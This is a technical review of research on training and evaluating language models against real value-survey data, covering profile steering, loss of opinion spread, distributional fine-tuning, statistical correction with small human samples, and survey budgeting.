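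Judges can be unstable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, and in 48 per cent of cases the models disagreed about whether the text was for or against the value. Ranking each text against others reduced these figures to 2.8 points and 29 per cent. PLURAL's judge had a detailed rubric for each dimension, which may explain why its agreement was much better. A judge from an unrelated model family would still be a stronger check.

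The evaluators were also judging which answer fitted their country, not themselves. One from Japan wrote that society there emphasises harmony, while they personally put more weight on individual expression. The researchers did ask which answer fitted each evaluator's own values, which is the more relevant question for steerability, but they didn't report the results because the sample was too small to represent a population.

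### Steering to real questionnaire profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested individual profiles instead of national averages. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans had filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 57 items measure the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory. Each score measures a value's importance to a person relative to that person's average. The researchers selected 152 profiles that were as different as possible, eight for each value.

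They also had models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, someone has a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours rely on this person for medication deliveries and a sister needs help with newborn twins.

A classifier gives each value a relevance *r*<sub>v</sub> of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question. The system multiplies this by the user's score *u*<sub>v</sub>:

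$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

The prompt then names the two values with the highest results. It also names up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average, and tells the model to give these lower priority. For a user who cares most about achievement and independence, the trained model recommended taking the residency. The untrained model recommended staying at home, whether or not the prompt included the user's demographics.

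To score an answer, another model rated how strongly it expressed each relevant value. The researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order in the user's profile, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A separate judge rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| What the model had | Match with the profile | Logic |
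|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Training for the selected values | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Training and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Real value scores made a large difference, but age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost none. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, as in EVALUESTEER. The same was true of Qwen3-8B (0.541 versus 0.399) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 versus 0.214).

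Much of this advantage came from naming the lower-priority values. In a separate run without that line, the match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the whole profile. A developer may therefore get a closer match from a line such as "puts achievement before security" than from a list of things the user cares about.

The scoring may exaggerate the benefit of selection, because the same kind of classifier chose the values for the prompt and decided which values counted in the score. When people rated the prompted answers, they found the selected values expressed only 0.19 points more strongly on a six-point scale than in the untrained model's answers. They did not rate answers from trained models, so the effect of training could be larger. None of the raters judged advice about a dilemma of their own.

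### Where the grounding was needed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used no survey answers in their training data. For each of the 19 values, they trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on about 137 pairs of model-written responses to the synthetic dilemmas. At test time, the system combined the adapters for the values it had selected from a real person's profile.

This worked because the two parts of the system need different information. A generator has been trained on enough text to write advice that puts achievement first. Only the questionnaire measured how much a particular person cares about achievement and which other values that person combines with it. With this design, a developer can use synthetic training pairs and focus on measuring real profiles.

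PLURAL, by contrast, puts no profile in the prompt, so the model can learn Indian values only from the training pairs. This makes grounding the pairs much more important.

A third design trains one model with whole profiles in the system message, so that it learns to weigh several values at once. Real combinations of values would improve its training pairs if invented profiles are too stereotyped to teach those trade-offs. This is plausible, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment didn't test invented profiles, so it can't show whether real ones are better.

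### Other comparisons with real survey data

Training on real survey answers doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method that predicts how national populations answer survey questions, without training the model on any survey answers. The method builds groups from public demographic statistics, has a model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the predicted answers. They compared it with a method by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on real answer distributions, testing both on 1,191 questions that weren't in the training data. The table gives each method's Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers. This is another measure of the gap between two distributions, and 0 means they match exactly.

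| | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country only | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Demographic groups, no survey answers | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |

Fine-tuning on real answers produced both the best and the worst results in the table. It did more harm than good on Qwen2.5-7B, but the same data helped the other three models, so the training method probably didn't suit Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, because the methods it compares differ in almost every respect. It also measures how well a model matches a population, not how well it follows a profile.

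Wu and colleagues also removed the demographic groups while keeping the multiple perspectives, which usually made predictions worse. But weighting groups by their estimated share of the population was no better than weighting them equally, partly because predictions for larger groups tended to be less accurate.

Kim and colleagues tested value profiles without training the models. They used 5 per cent of the OpinionQA data to build profiles for 22 American demographic groups, then had models predict each group's most common answers. Giving models the profile as well as the group's name raised accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B, from 51.2 to 55.7 for Phi-4 and from 56.8 to 59.1 for GLM-4. These gains are modest, and this study also didn't use invented profiles as a control.

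### The claims this evidence supports

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Survey-based training moves a small model closer to a country's average values | Good on the automatic measure in five countries, with human support in India and Japan |
| It teaches the model what distinguishes one country from another | Weak, as most of the movement was shared |
| Survey-based pairs work better than pairs from invented personas | One comparison in one country, in which the topics probably differed too |
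| Real value scores steer advice better than demographics | Good on three models, though the human check found a small effect |
| Training on survey-based profiles helps a model follow new people's profiles | Not tested in any of these experiments |

A developer needs evidence for the last claim to say that grounding "improves steerability". PRISM-X doesn't provide that evidence either, because its models weren't trained to follow written profiles.

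PLURAL's data would allow a first test. A developer could write a short profile for each of the 2,000 respondents, put it in the system message of that person's pairs, and train one model on the pairs from 1,600 respondents. A second copy of the model would train on the same respondents, but with their answers shuffled within each country and new pairs generated to match the shuffled answers. The developer would then measure *G* on the remaining 400 respondents. Since a generator also produced the labels for those 400, the final test should use new participants who fill in a values questionnaire and judge answers to their own questions.

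### Representing a population and respecting equality

Training on PLURAL barely changed the models' average error on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this dimension conflicts with the models' safety training, because matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. PLURAL doesn't filter out such views. If a respondent strongly agreed that men should have more right to a job, or that bribery is justifiable, the preferred response argues for that position. The researchers leave others to decide what to do with these preference pairs.

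Developers have good reason to keep respondents' unwelcome answers. Community Alignment's survey found that models already have values that differ from most people's. A developer who deletes unwelcome answers replaces the respondents' values with the developer's own, and users of the dataset may never find out. Deletion also makes the data a less accurate description of what people believe. A government that used the edited data to predict the reaction to an equality law would underestimate the opposition.

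The first argument against training on such views is that it may harm the people they disadvantage. If 60 per cent of a country thinks that men should come first when jobs are scarce, a model trained on the national average may argue this to a woman who is looking for work and is among the other 40 per cent. Repeating the view in millions of conversations could also make it harder to change, which no respondent asked for. And if equal treatment is a right, a majority against it isn't enough reason to train on that majority's view, however accurately the survey measured it.

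Defenders of representation can reply that a few unrepresentative companies decide what counts as a safety standard. That is a fair objection to the process, but a weaker objection to this norm, since nearly every country has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, though many with reservations.

Much of the conflict depends on what the developer is building. A simulation should keep the answers, because its purpose is to describe public opinion. Advice about a user's own life should usually follow the user's values, so a woman who wants to leave her job to raise children should get help with that plan. Advice that affects someone else's rights is different. If a manager's profile includes the belief that men deserve priority and he asks which of two applicants to hire, the profile shouldn't change the answer.

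A model trained on a national average is poorly suited to making these distinctions, because it has no information about who is asking and applies the same tendency to everyone. An individual profile at least links a view to a person who holds it. A developer can label the pairs that concern other people's rights, use them for measurement but not for training on advice, and publish this rule.

Some filtering happens even without a rule. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found it hardest to steer models towards power, status and achievement, and Kim and colleagues found that Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet barely moved away from benevolence and concern for others when told to reject them. People with unusual priorities, including many whose priorities harm nobody, therefore get a less faithful model. Developers should report errors for each value separately, because under GLOBE's overall error measure, a closer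 match on gender inequality counts as progress, just as a closer match on planning for the future does.

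## Checking whether training keeps the spread of opinion

Training can make a model better at predicting each person's answers but worse at representing the population. The best single guess about someone is the most common answer among people with the same profile, and a model that always gives that answer leaves out minority answers.

### Accuracy against spread

In the earlier four-point example, real respondents split 10/40/40/10 per cent. If a model has no information that tells them apart and answers in the same proportions, it matches a randomly chosen respondent 34 per cent of the time (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1²). If it splits its answers evenly between the two middle options, it matches 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but the model no longer gives the strong opinions at either end of the scale.

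Dispersion retention measures how much of the spread is left:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

The standard deviation is 0.81 for the real answers and 0.5 for the 0/50/50/0 split, so retention, the ratio of the second to the first, is about 0.62. A retention above 1 means the model exaggerates disagreement. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a retention of 0.5 leaves only a quarter of the variance.

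Retention can be high even when the distribution is wrong. The 20/40/40/0 split, in which all the strong agreement became strong disagreement, has a retention of 0.93, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.3 steps instead of 0.2. Developers therefore need both measures.

Accuracy and spread conflict only because profiles omit some of what determines people's answers. If a profile fully determined every answer, a perfectly accurate model would also keep the full spread of opinion, which is a retention of 1.

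### A test in twelve countries

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured both accuracy and spread on World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Each respondent had a profile of about 60 words covering their age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and rough position on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Ziaei used 15 questions for training and held out 6 for testing. The test set had 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

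The main comparison covers the Llama 3.1 70B base model and the stages of Tulu 3, a series of assistant models trained from it. Ziaei then used DPO to train the DPO version of Tulu 3 further on 100,000 survey answers.

| | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
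| Tulu 3 after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Commonest answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | |
| Commonest answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 | |

Survey training produced the most accurate of the 16 models in the study, but that model's answers had only half the spread of human answers. Most of the loss came earlier, from instruction tuning, which halved the spread while raising accuracy by less than one point. The base model exaggerated disagreement, but its answers were slightly closer to the real distributions than the most accurate model's.

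The last two rows provide a comparison for the 57.9 per cent figure. A list of each country's most common answers is more accurate than every model, although it uses only the country from each profile. The list has an unfair advantage because Ziaei compiled it from the test answers, while the models had never trained on those questions. Even so, a developer who reported only accuracy would have to rank the list first.

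The loss varied widely by country. The survey-trained model kept between 70 and 87 per cent of the spread in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but 60 per cent in China, 16 per cent in Ethiopia and 11 per cent in Nigeria. The base model had no such gap between the five Western countries and the rest. The gap appeared with instruction tuning, and survey training widened it.

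On one question, respondents rated whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the real average in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also gave the same answer for every respondent. An assistant should answer 1 when it speaks for itself, but the task here was to predict other people's answers.

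A model that gives one answer per profile cannot reach a retention of 1. From the full survey data, Ziaei estimated that a model giving the average answer for each profile would have a retention of only about 0.31, because the profiles explain roughly a tenth of the variance. By that standard, the Western figures are high and those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are low. Ziaei concludes that in these three countries the model discards differences that the profiles support. But the model may instead be guessing the most common answer for each profile. If that answer is 1 for every Nigerian profile, guessing 1 every time is right most often but produces no spread, even though the average answer varies between profiles.

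The study has only six test questions, and two of them help determine the map positions in the profiles. Leaving those two out lowered the model's retention to 0.43.

### Temperature and other repairs

Those results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers according to its own probabilities. If the survey-trained Tulu model's probabilities had been realistic, sampling would have restored the spread. It changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model was putting almost all its probability on a single answer to nearly every question. For a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, retention went from 0.62 to 0.65 after the same kind of training, with no improvement in Wasserstein distance.

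*More Is Not More* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended questions. Across seven models, raising the temperature or adding an instruction to be diverse barely changed the range of opinions.

Ziaei also tried mixing models by sending a random 5 per cent of the questions to a Qwen model without survey training. On the part of the test set reserved for this experiment, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

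This repair is partial, and some of it may be noise. Suppose a model gives the lowest answer on a ten-point scale for everyone, and a developer changes a random 5 per cent of those answers to 8. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.5. The real standard deviation for Nigerians on the question about wife-beating is 1.99, so retention would be 0.77, although the developer has added no information about who holds which view.

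Asking for the distribution directly had a larger effect. When GPT-4o assigned a probability to each answer and a program sampled answers from those probabilities, retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Accuracy dropped by about 12 points. The method restored the spread on the question about wife-beating but doubled it on the one about the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees.

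### Training on whole distributions

Developers can also train a model to predict the share of people who give each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulation, which simulates individuals and adds up their answers, from estimation, which predicts the distribution of answers directly.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset for training models to estimate how groups answer survey questions. It has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Democrats or people on low incomes. Each prompt names one group and asks one question. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*‖*q*), between the group's real shares for the options, *p*(*a*), and the model's probabilities, *q*(*a*). This is the same relative entropy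 that raking minimises. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, even if they are a minority of the group.

The researchers tested four models on OpinionQA, which contains other Pew questions, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. They report that training cut the Wasserstein distance by 32 to 46 per cent on OpinionQA, compared with the best alternative, and by 39 to 42 per cent on the other set. The OpinionQA distances they list work out at 32 to 40 per cent. For Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.178, and resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, so the trained model was still about three times as far away as sampling error alone would put it. (These distances use a different scaling from Ziaei's, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

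The improvement extended to groups that weren't in the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, for example, but training Llama-2-7B on it still closed about 45 per cent of the gap between prompting and the resampled human answers for age groups. The trained model's predictions also changed sensibly with the group in the prompt. Its predictions for one level of education were closest to the real answers of people with similar schooling, which wasn't true of the untrained model.

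Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same loss on national answers to the World Values Survey. They trained on 150 questions in 46 countries, then tested on other countries, later questions and a separate Pew survey. The table shows how similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct's predictions were to the real distributions, with 1 meaning identical.

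| | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

New questions were harder than new countries. The last column shows a check like the swapped profiles in the previous section, with a random country in the prompt. The trained model still kept about four-fifths of its average gain, so most of what it learned was how people in general spread their answers across a question's options, and much less was about any one country. All the models' answers also varied less from country to country than real people's do, as did those of PLURAL's country models, so training on distributions can restore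 disagreement within a country and still make countries look too alike.

### Whether the training target explains the results

It would be easy to conclude that training on individual answers destroys the spread and training on distributions preserves it. The mathematics doesn't support this. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss on one person's answer is −log *q*(*a*). Averaged over many people with the same prompt, this becomes

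$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where *H*(*p*), the entropy of the real answers, doesn't depend on the model. The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*, exactly as it is in SubPOP. Ziaei argues that this kind of loss pushes a model towards the average answer for each profile, but that is a property of squared error, not of this loss.

Suh and colleagues tested several targets on Llama-2-7B. These are the Wasserstein distances:

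| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Only the group's commonest answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 single answers in the real proportions | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 single answers in the real proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The real shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Single answers did nearly as well as the shares, as long as they appeared in the right proportions. Replacing them with the most common answer removed most of the benefit.

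*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) provides stronger evidence that individual answers can be enough. The study fine-tuned four small models on single answers from three surveys, including the World Values Survey, and measured how often two answers drawn from the same model would match. This match rate is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is 0.34 for the real answers in the four-point example and 0.5 for the 0/50/50/0 split. Before training, three of the four models had match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate for two people from the same demographic group. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of model to human match rates was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model and survey. One model got worse with smaller training sets before improving with larger ones.

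This measure also has a limitation, because it gives a polarised population split 40/10/10/40 the same score as a moderate one split 10/40/40/10. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's score can't differ from the human score by more than the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1.

Differences in measurement and training probably explain why Ziaei found a collapse and they didn't. They measured the model's probabilities, while Ziaei's main results use only the most probable answer. Ziaei fine-tuned one Qwen model in the ordinary way, with a retention of 0.68, but ran the temperature test only on models trained with DPO.

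The second difference is DPO itself. In Ziaei's pairs, the preferred response is a respondent's own answer and the rejected one is a different answer from someone else. Suppose that, for a given profile, answer A is preferred to answer B in a share *s* of the pairs. The formula for the best possible model in the first section then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

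Ziaei set β to 0.05, so the exponent is 20. If A wins 55 per cent of the pairs, the odds of 1.22 raised to the 20th power become a factor of 55. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, but it still pushes a slim majority towards certainty. A larger β would weaken the effect, though Ziaei didn't test one.

A reward can also narrow the spread of opinion even if it uses the real distribution. In another experiment, Ziaei trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer according to how common it was in the respondent's country. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, but retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

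A developer who wants to keep the spread of opinion should therefore first check the loss and how the model produces its answers. Individual records are still useful as training data.

### What to report

No single measure catches every failure, so a team should report several together:

| Measure | Compare it with | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each person | The commonest answer, overall and by country | Following a profile |
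| Gain from steering, *G* | Zero, the result if the profile makes no difference | Following a profile |
| Wasserstein or total variation distance | The distance between two random halves of the real sample | Representing a population |
| Dispersion retention, by country and question | 1, and the most that the profiles can support | Representing a population |
| Differences between groups | The same differences among real people | Representing a population |
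| Correlations between questions | The real correlations | Representing a population |

The team should report dispersion retention separately for the most probable answers and for sampled ones. It should report retention by country as well as the average, because retention averaged 0.50 across countries but was 0.87 for Great Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria.

The last row can give a different ranking from the others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups with the same base model given a persona prompt. The fine-tuned model came closer to World Values Survey answers on single questions for eight of ten groups. But it scored only 0.09 for matching the survey's pattern of correlations between questions, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model and nearly 1 for two halves of the survey. Both models'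 scores are poor, and the correlations are rough with ten groups.

An assistant that has a user's value profile should follow it rather than try to match the population's spread of opinion. If the profile puts security first, the advice should always reflect that, even if a fifth of similar people would choose the riskier option. When the profile doesn't cover the question, the assistant can ask the user or set out the options instead of guessing.

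If it does guess, it will be wrong more often about people with uncommon views. In the four-point example, the model that gives only middle answers matches half of the people with moderate views and nobody with strong ones, yet its overall accuracy is still 40 per cent. Teams building assistants should therefore also report accuracy for people whose answers are uncommon in their own group.

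## What grounding costs and how to divide a budget

Most of the checks recommended so far need answers from real people, which are the expensive part of grounding. Survey and census files are often free, and text from a language model costs very little.

### Cost per usable profile

Published prices are scarce. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM-X participants £12 an hour for an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. That comes to £10.40 per person, or about £5,500 for all 530, before platform fees, staff and model costs. The participants made over 67,000 preference judgements, so each judgement cost about 8p in pay.

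For generated text, *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) assumes a price of $0.002 per response. The table applies these two rates to each kind of source, so every figure in it is a calculation. Of the two rates, only the £12 an hour is a price someone paid.

| Source | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Value survey file | $0.002 per profile | One model response to rewrite each record |
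| Census tables | Nothing per profile | They supply the mix of people but no values |
| Crowdworker study | £10.40 per person | 52 minutes at £12 an hour |
| Long interview | £24 per person | Two hours at the same rate |
| Chat log | $0.87 per advice request with a value tension | One response for each of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, divided by about 1,100 usable requests |
| Invented profile | $0.002 per profile | One model response |

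Staff time can easily cost more than this. If writing and checking the conversion code takes 20 days at £300 a day (both assumed), that work costs £4 per profile for 1,500 survey respondents, or 4p per profile for 150,000. If a quarter of crowdworkers give unusable answers, the pay per usable profile also rises, from £10.40 to £13.87.

Ziaei calls two-hour interviews prohibitively expensive for most global survey datasets. Interviewing all 97,220 respondents in the latest World Values Survey wave would cost about £2.3 million in pay alone. Since broad survey answers predicted people's other answers as well as interviews did, interviews are hard to justify unless a team needs people's own words.

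The cost gap between human and generated data is clearest for training pairs. PLURAL's design implies 410,000 pairs. Collecting one human judgement on each would cost about £33,000 at 8p per judgement. Generating the pairs would take roughly 900,000 model responses, which would cost $1,800 at the assumed price.

### How a small human sample corrects a large synthetic one

When a team uses a model to estimate what share of a population agrees with a statement, generating more synthetic answers reduces random error but not the model's bias. If half the population agrees and the model is off by 10 percentage points, its estimate is about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people (0.25/0.1²), however many answers it generates. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a measure of this kind for questions with two possible answers.

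*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with small human samples on World Values Survey questions. In 60.8 per cent of cases, the average of two randomly chosen respondents was closer to the true average than the synthetic average was. That share rose to over 86 per cent with 16 respondents and 97.6 per cent with 128. Paying 128 people for ten minutes each would cost £256 at the PRISM-X rate.

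A human sample can also measure the model's bias. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the team collects answers from *n* people and has the model predict the answer of each of them. The model also predicts answers for *N* other people whose demographics are known. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\lambda\hat y_i\right)$$

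where *y* is a person's real answer and *ŷ* is the model's prediction.

With λ = 1, the correction subtracts the model's measured error from its estimate. Suppose the model predicts 61 per cent agreement in the wider population. Among 500 people who answered the question themselves, it predicted 60 per cent, but only 45 per cent agreed. The model is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 46 per cent. A smaller λ gives the model less influence, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the human average.

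### How many people the synthetic answers are worth

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that with unlimited synthetic answers and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is Var(*y*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*. Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. The human answers are therefore worth

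$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Correlation | Worth of 500 human answers, best λ | Worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 1,250 |

These figures assume that the 500 people are a random sample of the population, the synthetic respondents have the same mix of backgrounds, and the model never trained on the 500 people's answers. The middle column also assumes the team knows the best λ, which in practice it has to estimate. The last column assumes the model's answers vary as much as people's do. With a weak model, using λ = 1 is worse than ignoring the synthetic answers.

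The figures concern the precision of an average, not the quality of training data. Correcting the average from 61 to 46 per cent doesn't change any synthetic person's answer or show which answers are wrong.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers can use effective sample size to choose the mix of human and model answers for a given budget. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* estimates the savings for an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups, at an assumed $8 per person. Replacing the 2,000 participants with 500 people for calibration and 3,246 model answers cuts the cost from $16,000 to about $4,006, of which the model answers account for $6.49. But the example assumes a remaining bias of only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the differences between human and model answers have a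 standard deviation of 0.2, 500 pairs can measure the bias only to within about 0.018, so the team couldn't confirm that assumption.

Correlations also tend to be low. A model that gives everyone the same answer is no use here, even if that answer is close to the average. Ziaei's survey-trained model, for example, couldn't replace any respondents on the question about wife-beating.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested correction on 68 behavioural economics questions and 133 questions from a large US election survey. The best λ was zero for 26 of the economics questions and 40 of the election questions. With equal numbers of people per question, correction reduced the squared error by 3.6 per cent on the economics questions and 1.5 per cent on the election questions. Correction therefore made answers from 500 people about as accurate as uncorrected answers from 519 people on the economics questions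 and 508 on the election questions.

They gained more by giving some questions more respondents than others. Their rule is

$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where *w*<sub>q</sub> is the importance of question *q*, *A*<sub>q</sub> is the variance left after correction, and *c*<sub>q</sub> is the cost per answer. For two equally important and equally expensive questions with remaining variances of 1 and 0.25, the rule splits 900 answers 600 to 300. The summed variance is then 10 per cent lower than with 450 answers each. Using *A*<sub>q</sub> values predicted from other questions with known human answers, the full method reduced the squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 per cent. It is useful only if different people can answer different questions.

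### Errors before and after correction

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested correction on three averages from US surveys: daily energy intake, people's living standards compared with their parents', and ratings of the Supreme Court's political neutrality. The researchers generated answers in four ways with small open models, and also used GPT-4o mini for the two prompting methods. They then corrected each estimate with 100 human answers. Errors in the table are percentages of the true average.

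| Source of the synthetic answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Worth of 100 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 104 |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 107 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 102 |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 101 |

The paper gives the bias of purely synthetic estimates as 24 to 86 per cent. The 24 per cent comes from a baseline that used no language model. It reused the previous day's answers for diet and picked random answers for the opinion questions. The bias of the four language model methods ranged from 35 to 86 per cent.

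The large fall in error came mostly from the 100 people. The average λ was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages. Personas improved precision most on diet, where adding them to 100 people gave the same precision as 114 people alone. With λ fixed at 1, adding personas reduced the precision to that of only 57 to 68 people on average.

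Personas helped more than demographics on diet, even though they were less accurate for individuals. Their average error was 1,418 kcal a day, compared with 1,257 for demographics, when the true average intake was 1,766. Correction can remove an error that is similar for everyone, so its success depends more on whether predictions rise and fall with people's real answers than on how close they are to them. Even the most accurate method was off by 815 kcal per person, and correcting the average doesn't fix those individual errors.

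A single correction can also increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to all the diet data, the error fell in six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women.

### Dividing human answers between fine-tuning and correction

A team shouldn't correct a model with the same answers it used for fine-tuning, because the model may have memorised them, so its error on those people will look close to zero. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had this problem with 74 people from a South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation. The real respondents rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on a four-point scale, while one fine-tuned model's average was 1.57. Correcting it with the same 74 people's answers raised the estimate only to 1.58.

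Correction can also make a good estimate slightly worse, because a small human sample has its own random error. One of the prompted models in the same study went from 2.02 before correction to 2.11 after it.

Krsteski and colleagues tested five ways of dividing 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction, with between 10 and 80 per cent going to fine-tuning. Error was lowest with 20 per cent for fine-tuning and 80 per cent for correction. Precision was highest with 80 per cent for fine-tuning, but that result was very uncertain. They recommend keeping 60 to 80 per cent for correction. This recommendation is based on one question in one survey, so it is a starting point rather than a general rule.

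They instead advise teams that want the best possible generator for follow-up questions to fine-tune directly on the available answers. Teams that generate training data are closer to this situation, but they still need to hold out some people for testing.

Fine-tuning and correction together can save much more when the model has better information. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) estimated average wine scores with 48 to 54 per cent fewer human ratings than they would have needed using human ratings alone. Their model could read each wine's review, which probably reveals more about the wine's score than a person's demographics reveal about their opinions. With very small samples, prompting followed by correction did better than fine-tuning. Teams can also use every answer for both fine-tuning and correction by training one copy of the model on each half of the data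 and correcting each copy with the other half.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2026) reports that its fine-tuning method reduced the real data needed by 53 to 69 per cent across five survey datasets. That is encouraging for teams that need whole response distributions, but they would still need current human answers to check the simulated ones.

### A budget for a country with an old survey

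A university team might have £15,000, excluding staff, to build value profiles for a country with a 2018 value survey of 1,500 people and a 2024 census. It pays £12 an hour and assumes platform fees add a third. It sets aside £1,000 for generation.

The team starts with the free files and reweights the 2018 respondents to the 2024 census by age, sex and region. This corrects the mix of people but doesn't account for any changes in opinion since 2018.

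The first purchase should be a new sample of 400 people, who spend 15 minutes answering 20 value questions from the old survey. At £4 per person, this costs £1,600. The questionnaire should also include a few questions on facts the census records, such as home ownership, to check whether the online sample is unusual.

For a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 5.5 points between the two samples one time in 20. One of the 20 questions will therefore probably look as though it has changed even if none has. The results determine what the team buys next:

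| Result | Next purchase |
|---|---|
| One or two questions have moved | Keep the old records and pay 600 people to compare responses in 52-minute sessions (£8,320) |
| A few related questions have moved, such as those on trust in government | Ask 600 more people only those questions, for five minutes each (£800), then run the same comparison study |
| Many questions have moved | Run a new 30-minute value survey with 1,000 people (£8,000) and cut the comparison study to 250 people (£3,470) |
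| The sample doesn't match the census on known facts | Find a better sample before buying anything else |

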